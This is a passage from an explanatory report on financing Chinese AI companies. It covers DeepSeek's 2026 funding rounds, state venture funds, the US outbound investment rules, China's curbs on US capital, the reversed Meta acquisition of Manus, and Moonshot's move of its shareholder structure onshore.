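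By then 01.AI had stopped selling access to its own models, having closed its public model platform in September. It now adapts other companies' open-weight models, including DeepSeek's and Zhipu's, for business customers. A venture fund looking for the next frontier laboratory would have little reason to invest, but 01.AI may still suit a district that wants offices, jobs and help for local manufacturers. It is probably also less risky than a company that has to pay for ever larger training runs.

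### DeepSeek's two rounds

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) lists the largest contributions, and Sun's *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026) describes the terms. Both draw on press reports, mainly from the American technology publication The Information.

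| Investor | Billion yuan | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, the founder | 20 | Keeps control of the company |
| Tencent | 10 | No votes, five-year lock-up |
| CATL, a battery maker | 5 | No votes, five-year lock-up |
| JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital | 3 each | No votes, five-year lock-up |
| National AI fund | 1 | Direct shares, votes, no lock-up |

Most investors put their money into a limited partnership that Liang controls, and the partnership holds the DeepSeek shares. They get financial information and priority in later rounds, but no say in how the company is run. The national AI fund was reportedly the only exception. Reuters repeated these terms in *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) but could not immediately verify them.

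Tencent paid ten times as much as the national fund and got worse terms, so the size of the investment can't explain the difference. The votes are worth very little, because 1 billion yuan buys about 0.3% of the company at a valuation of $50 billion, far too little to outvote Liang. The freedom to sell is worth more, and so is being a registered shareholder without depending on the founder's partnership.

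The government has plenty of bargaining power without a large stake, because a company like DeepSeek needs official approval to list in China and official goodwill to build data centres. Another possible explanation is that a fund that manages public money is unable or unwilling to hand it to a partnership that a private businessman controls.

The *Financial Times* had reported in May that the Big Fund was in talks to lead the round. Sun finds it puzzling that the AI fund appeared later, but nearly all of the AI fund's money comes from the Big Fund's third phase, so the state may have just invested through a different fund. The bigger change was in the state's role, from possible lead investor to contributor of about 2% of the money.

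DeepSeek began a second round within weeks, seeking at least 10 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion. In late July it told some investors that it was suspending the deal, partly because Liang was annoyed by online reports of his remarks to investors in the first round, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The round resumed and grew to 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors. DeepSeek doubled its target during the round because Nvidia's high-end chips were becoming more expensive and it wanted a reserve in case the AI boom ended, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026), which cites The Information.

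State investors supplied about 27% of DeepSeek's second round, or some 28 billion yuan, compared with about 1 billion in June. China Mobile alone contributed 7.7% of the money, or roughly 8 billion yuan, according to Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Monolith, a private investor that had joined ZhenFund in Moonshot's angel round, contributed almost as much, at 7.2%. Yicai puts DeepSeek's post-money valuation at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion).

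China Mobile and China Telecom both invested through a pooled partnership, which holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. If this partnership has the same terms as the June one, China Mobile paid about eight times as much as the national AI fund and got no votes. State ownership alone did not entitle an investor to hold shares directly, though an exception seems to have been made for the central government's own AI fund.

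### Does state money find good companies?

The best evidence on government venture capital in Chinese AI covers thousands of much smaller companies. Beraja and colleagues combined two commercial databases of venture deals with China's company registration records and identified 1,863 government funds with $912 billion in total capital by mid-2023. Much of the money passes through intermediate funds, so they traced it through up to four layers of ownership, until they could link more than 90% of it to companies that make or sell something. The funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

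The study measured a company's performance by how much software it had produced. At the time of investment, the average privately backed company had produced three times as much as the average government-backed one. The government-backed companies then grew faster, by around 500% by the end of 2023, but the privately backed companies had still produced more in total.

Both results can be true because the government-backed companies started with so few products. A hypothetical company with two products that grows by 500% ends up with 12, while one with six that grows by 300% ends up with 24. The faster growth is evidence against the view that officials waste the money on hopeless companies, but it doesn't show that the investment caused the growth or that anyone wanted the software.

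Among the 4,115 companies with both government and private backing, about 71% received government money first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the company directly than when the money had come through another fund, and the effect was strongest for companies with a weak record. The researchers think private investors treat a direct government investment as a sign that a company fits official policy. This is plausible, but a government fund with orders to invest early would often invest first even if private investors ignored its choices.

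The study defines an AI company very broadly, as any firm whose registered business description contains a term such as "big data", "robotics" or "automation". About 1.4 million firms meet this definition, so the results describe the typical small technology company better than they describe a frontier laboratory. At Moonshot and DeepSeek, private money came first and most of the state money came after the company had proved itself, which is the reverse of the usual order.

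The strongest argument for government funds is that they reach regions with few private investors. Private venture firms cluster in the rich coastal regions, and the study finds that some poorer provinces have almost none, while government funds are spread roughly in line with AI companies. A founder in an inland city may have no other investor to approach. This argument barely applies to the tigers, whose founders could already meet Alibaba, Tencent and the best-known venture firms. Frontier laboratories need more money for chips, which the state was supplying in very large amounts by late 2026.

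*Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) lists poorly informed investment, signs of a bubble, and the crowding out of expert private funds as risks of state-backed investment. Those private funds may retreat to later rounds, where good companies are easier to recognise. That would seriously harm seed investing, but the paper's evidence dates from about 2019. Since then, ZhenFund, HSG and Monolith have still been able to invest in Moonshot at the start, and the state has mostly competed with late-stage investors.

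Beraja and colleagues say that more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the spending, and they warn that officials' discretion creates a risk of corruption. Their data also end in 2023, before cities began competing for the tigers. Three city governments had funds in Baichuan's 2024 round, shortly before it retreated from general models. Investors from five cities backed Zhipu, and those investments look good given its share price. But Zhipu already had Meituan, Ant, Alibaba and Tencent among its backers, and five cities buying shares in the same well-known company is close to the duplication that cities are supposed to avoid under the 2026 rules.

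## How American and Chinese restrictions changed cross-border investment

American money used to reach Chinese start-ups through dollar funds. A US university endowment or pension fund joined a dollar fund as a limited partner, and the dollar fund's managers, often in Beijing or Hong Kong, bought shares in a Cayman Islands holding company. The holding company owned the Chinese business through subsidiaries, or controlled it through variable interest entity (VIE) contracts where Chinese law limited foreign ownership. Both Moonshot and MiniMax used this arrangement, which is called a red-chip structure.

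Investors liked holding shares governed by familiar law. They could sell those shares for dollars in a New York or Hong Kong listing without taking money out through China's currency controls. If an endowment supplies 10% of a fund that owns 5% of a start-up, the endowment has a 0.5% interest in the start-up but no vote, and it may not know that the company exists.

Sequoia Capital ran the best-known version of this business. In June 2023, at about the time its China arm joined Moonshot's angel round, it announced that it would split into three independent firms by March 2024, with the China arm becoming HSG. Sequoia blamed confusion over the shared brand and conflicts between the companies each arm had backed. Politics was probably a large part of the decision, because the US government had been preparing investment restrictions for some time and President Biden signed them two months after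 the announcement. The split ended the American firm's involvement in HSG's business but did not return the money Americans had already committed to the China funds, which typically last ten years or more.

### The American rule

Biden's order led to a rule that took effect on 2 January 2025. U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) defines a US person as any American citizen or permanent resident, any entity organised under American law, including its foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. A partner at a Beijing fund who holds a green card is therefore a US person, even if the fund isn't.

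The rule bans some investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology. It allows others, but the investor must notify Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. How the rule treats an AI investment depends on the system's purpose and the number of calculations used to train it. In October 2026 Treasury proposed a much simpler test.

| AI system the Chinese company develops | Rule in force | October 2026 proposal |
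|---|---|---|
| For military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Ban | Ban |
| Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Ban | Ban |
| Trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Ban | Ban |
| Trained with more than 10²³ operations | Notify | Ban |
| For cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots | Notify | Ban |
| Any other AI system | No restriction | Ban |

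DeepSeek's V3 model falls between the two general thresholds. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The same method gives about 3.0 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's K2 model, from 2025. An American could therefore have bought shares in a company whose largest model was K2, as long as they notified Treasury. If the company then trained a model with three and a half times as much computing, a further purchase would be illegal.

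Even below that threshold, the rule bans investment in a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List if the company does anything that would normally require notification. The department added Zhipu to the list in January 2025.

The rule is more lenient toward limited partners. It can apply to an American who joins a foreign fund knowing that it will probably invest in Chinese AI, chips or quantum technology, if the fund then makes a deal that the rule would restrict for an American. The examples below assume a Chinese-run fund that buys Moonshot shares.

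| American in the fund | Position under the current rule |
|---|---|
| Endowment that committed $20 million in 2022 | No restriction |
| Family office that commits $1 million in 2026 | No restriction, because the commitment is no more than $2 million |
| Endowment that commits $20 million in 2026, with a binding promise that its money won't go into restricted deals | No restriction, but the fund must use other investors' money |
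| The same endowment without that promise | Must notify, or may not take part, depending on Moonshot's models |
| Green-card holder who helps run the fund | May not approve a banned deal, but can step aside from the decision |

An American firm that is a fund's general partner or investment adviser must take all reasonable steps to stop the fund from making banned deals. Listed shares are generally exempt, so an American who can't buy into a company's private round may be able to buy its shares once they are listed in Hong Kong. Guidance from December 2025 appears to extend the exemption to IPO buyers if the shares are already listed when the buyers receive them, according to *Navigating the U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (Wolber and Bhavsar, 2026).

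The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Treasury can also force a sale, and a wilful violation can lead to prison. Wolber and Bhavsar knew of no public enforcement action as of April 2026. AiSeek's *U.S. Treasury proposes expanding high-tech investment restrictions on China* (2026), an aggregated news report, describes a $200,000 fine in July over an unreported investment of $92,500 in a Chinese AI and robotics company. If the report is right, Treasury can act even on deals well below ZhenFund's old $500,000 ceiling.

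### A wider ban

The COINS Act, which became law on 18 December 2025, put Treasury's outbound investment programme into statute and extended it to more technologies and countries (Orrick, *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments*, 2025). Congress left the details to Treasury, which published its proposed rule on 22 October 2026. Comments are due by 7 December. The final rule is due by 13 March 2027, and the existing rule applies until Treasury finishes the new one, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*. The proposed rule is not retroactive.

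The US Treasury's proposal would drop the computing thresholds and ban US investment in any Chinese company that develops an AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The proposal uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, but defines it to include ordinary agent software and industrial robots. The rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026). A typical angel investment is well above that minimum.

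The US Treasury says investment can speed up technologies that China could use for weapons, codebreaking and surveillance. It is particularly concerned about the help that investors provide along with money, including higher standing, management advice and access to talent and other investors. Seed funds offer founders much the same help. According to Kharon, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that American retirees' savings had helped build up China's military and economy.

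The U.S. Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the first 21 months of its outbound investment programme, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That could mean that the rule deterred investors, that few had wanted to invest anyway, or that some failed to report.

Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* describes concerns that the rules disadvantage Americans against unrestricted foreign rivals and make American executives a liability to foreign employers. Those executives would have to notify Treasury personally of certain deals they direct. Wolber and Bhavsar criticise the current rule's "hazy" standard for how thoroughly an investor must check a company.

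A more basic objection to the American restrictions is that China can replace the money. DeepSeek's two rounds alone raised more than 150 billion yuan, and at that scale a ban on American money makes little difference. American contacts and advice may be harder to replace, though Moonshot's founder had already worked at Google and Meta.

### Beijing's rules and unpublished instructions

China has had a published system for reviewing foreign investment on security grounds since 2021. It covers "key technologies" and important internet products when a foreign investor acquires more than half of a company or gains significant influence over it. The parties must file before the deal closes. Officials have 15 working days to decide whether to review the deal, then 30 for a general review or 60 for a special review, which they can extend. Failing to file carries no specific penalty, so most foreign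 investors and their advisers saw little benefit in filing, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). A seed investor with a small stake and no special powers would normally fall outside this system.

In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planning agency, and other agencies reportedly went much further, privately telling several technology companies to reject "capital of US origin" unless the government approved it. Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) attributes this to unnamed people and identifies Moonshot as one of the companies. StepFun and ByteDance reportedly received similar guidance. The government has not published the instruction, so there is no official definition of US capital, no deadline for a decision and no stated way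 to appeal.

China's securities regulator still allows red-chip structures under its 2023 listing rules. But in March 2026 it confirmed that it had asked some companies to dismantle theirs before listing, citing concerns about ownership transparency and regulatory risk. Only one red-chip company reportedly received clearance for a Hong Kong listing in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 20 over a comparable period in 2025, according to Withers.

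MiniMax and Zhipu listed just before this became clear. Zhipu listed its mainland company directly, but MiniMax could still list through a Cayman company. Moonshot now has to do much more legal work than MiniMax did.

### Manus

ZhenFund backed Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, well before the Manus agent appeared in March 2025. Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture firm, then led a $75 million round in the spring of 2025 at a valuation of about $500 million. If that was the post-money valuation, investors in the round bought about 15% of the company.

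By May, the US Treasury was examining Benchmark's investment in Manus. The case was difficult under the American rule because Manus had built its agent on Western language models. The rule covers an application that runs on someone else's model only if its developer designs or substantially modifies that model.

Manus cut its Chinese operations and moved its headquarters and senior researchers to Singapore. Rhodium Group says the move made it hard for Treasury to justify its review. The October proposal would extend the rules to agent software and to companies that do their main business in China or are under Chinese control or direction, wherever they are headquartered.

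Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion and that no Chinese owners would remain. China's commerce ministry said on 8 January that it would check whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and outbound investment. On 27 April the NDRC's security review office prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. This was the first foreign acquisition China had publicly blocked under the 2021 system.

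The announcement was one line long. Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026) gives national security as the reason. Withers cites commentators who offer plausible but unofficial explanations: Manus's Chinese research team and core algorithms, possible exports of restricted technology and Chinese users' data, and the failure to file for review. Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies saw the case as a warning to companies that move to Singapore to avoid Chinese regulation, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026).

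By June, Manus's early investors were planning to buy it back from Meta, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August, Tencent, ZhenFund, HSG and others, but not Benchmark, bought the company for $2 billion. Tencent acquired Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder, a person close to Manus told Caixin (*Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer*, 2026). By September, the original founders were running Manus independently again.

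The reversal undid one of the best outcomes a seed investor can hope for, a sale for cash within a few years. Early investors had reportedly sold their entire stakes to Meta. Suppose a seed fund owned 5% and received $100 million. Buying back the same stake at the same valuation would cost $100 million, and the fund might not be able to sell the shares again for years. If it had already paid the money out to its limited partners, it would have to ask them to return it, raise more or buy through a different fund. ZhenFund hasn't disclosed how much it received from Meta or paid in August.

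The new stake may still be a bargain. Manus's annual recurring revenue grew from about $100 million when Meta bought the company to between $400 million and $500 million by June, according to Chinese press reports in 凤凰网科技's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026). The price therefore fell from about 20 times revenue to four or five times. But some of the growth came from Meta's advertising system, which Manus may no longer be able to rely on.

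Benchmark, the American investor, seems to have done well. At a $2 billion price, shares from its round were worth about four times what investors had paid less than a year earlier. If Benchmark kept the proceeds, it exited with cash, while ZhenFund was again waiting for an exit.

Other seed investors can still sell to Chinese companies or wait for a Hong Kong listing. But a sale to an American buyer is now much less attractive, because Beijing may reverse it months after closing. Buyers will probably want to hold back part of the price until that risk has passed, and fewer bidders usually means lower prices. The policy could also backfire, because founders who want foreign buyers now have a reason to leave China before they build anything, rather than after a product succeeds. A later move may become even harder under China's new outbound investment rules, which, according to Law360's *China's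 New Outbound Investment Rule Reshapes Deal Risk*, include security reviews and personal liability.

### Moving Moonshot's shareholders to China

Moonshot first tried to get permission to keep its offshore structure. During its $2 billion round in the spring of 2026, it told shareholders by email that it would start dismantling the structure, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The company planned a joint venture that would let dollar funds, including those of ZhenFund and HSG, stay on as foreign shareholders. StepFun has reportedly been restructuring too.

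Moonshot hasn't published the details, but such a restructuring usually starts with an agreement on how much of the Chinese company each Cayman shareholder should receive. The Cayman company buys back or cancels the old shares, and each investor or its holding vehicle takes a matching stake in the Chinese company. The Chinese company then ends its VIE contracts and prepares to list its shares in Hong Kong.

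A 5% holder should still own 5% afterwards, but Chinese company law now governs the shareholders' rights, and proceeds may have to pass through currency controls. Investors may owe tax even though they haven't sold anything for cash. China also limits foreign ownership of many internet services, so a joint venture may have to keep foreign holdings below a ceiling.

Under the American rule, US investors could keep Cayman shares they bought before 2025. But exchanging those shares for shares in a Chinese joint venture might count as a new investment, which the rule could ban or require the investor to report. The investor might then have to choose between selling and asking Treasury for an exemption.

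### Is a Chinese-run fund American money?

Under the current American rule, American money alone does not make a fund a US person if it is organised in the Cayman Islands and run by Chinese managers in Beijing. The fund becomes subject to American control rules if an American is its general partner or adviser, or holds more than half the votes. Otherwise the rule applies to the American limited partners and any American managers, and the fund itself can buy Moonshot shares.

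The answer on the Chinese side is less certain. Read literally, "capital of US origin" could include every dollar an American endowment puts into ZhenFund or HSG, but it could also mean only money from American-run firms such as Benchmark. Moonshot's joint-venture plan would let Chinese-run dollar funds stay, which supports the narrower reading, at least for existing shareholders.

The Manus buyback is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. ZhenFund and HSG could both take part, while Benchmark stayed out. But ZhenFund and HSG may have used yuan funds, and Benchmark may have preferred to keep its cash. Neither case shows whether a Chinese-run fund with American limited partners can buy new shares in Moonshot without approval. A manager raising a new dollar fund can reduce the risk by looking for limited partners in the Gulf or South-East Asia, or avoid it by raising a yuan fund instead.
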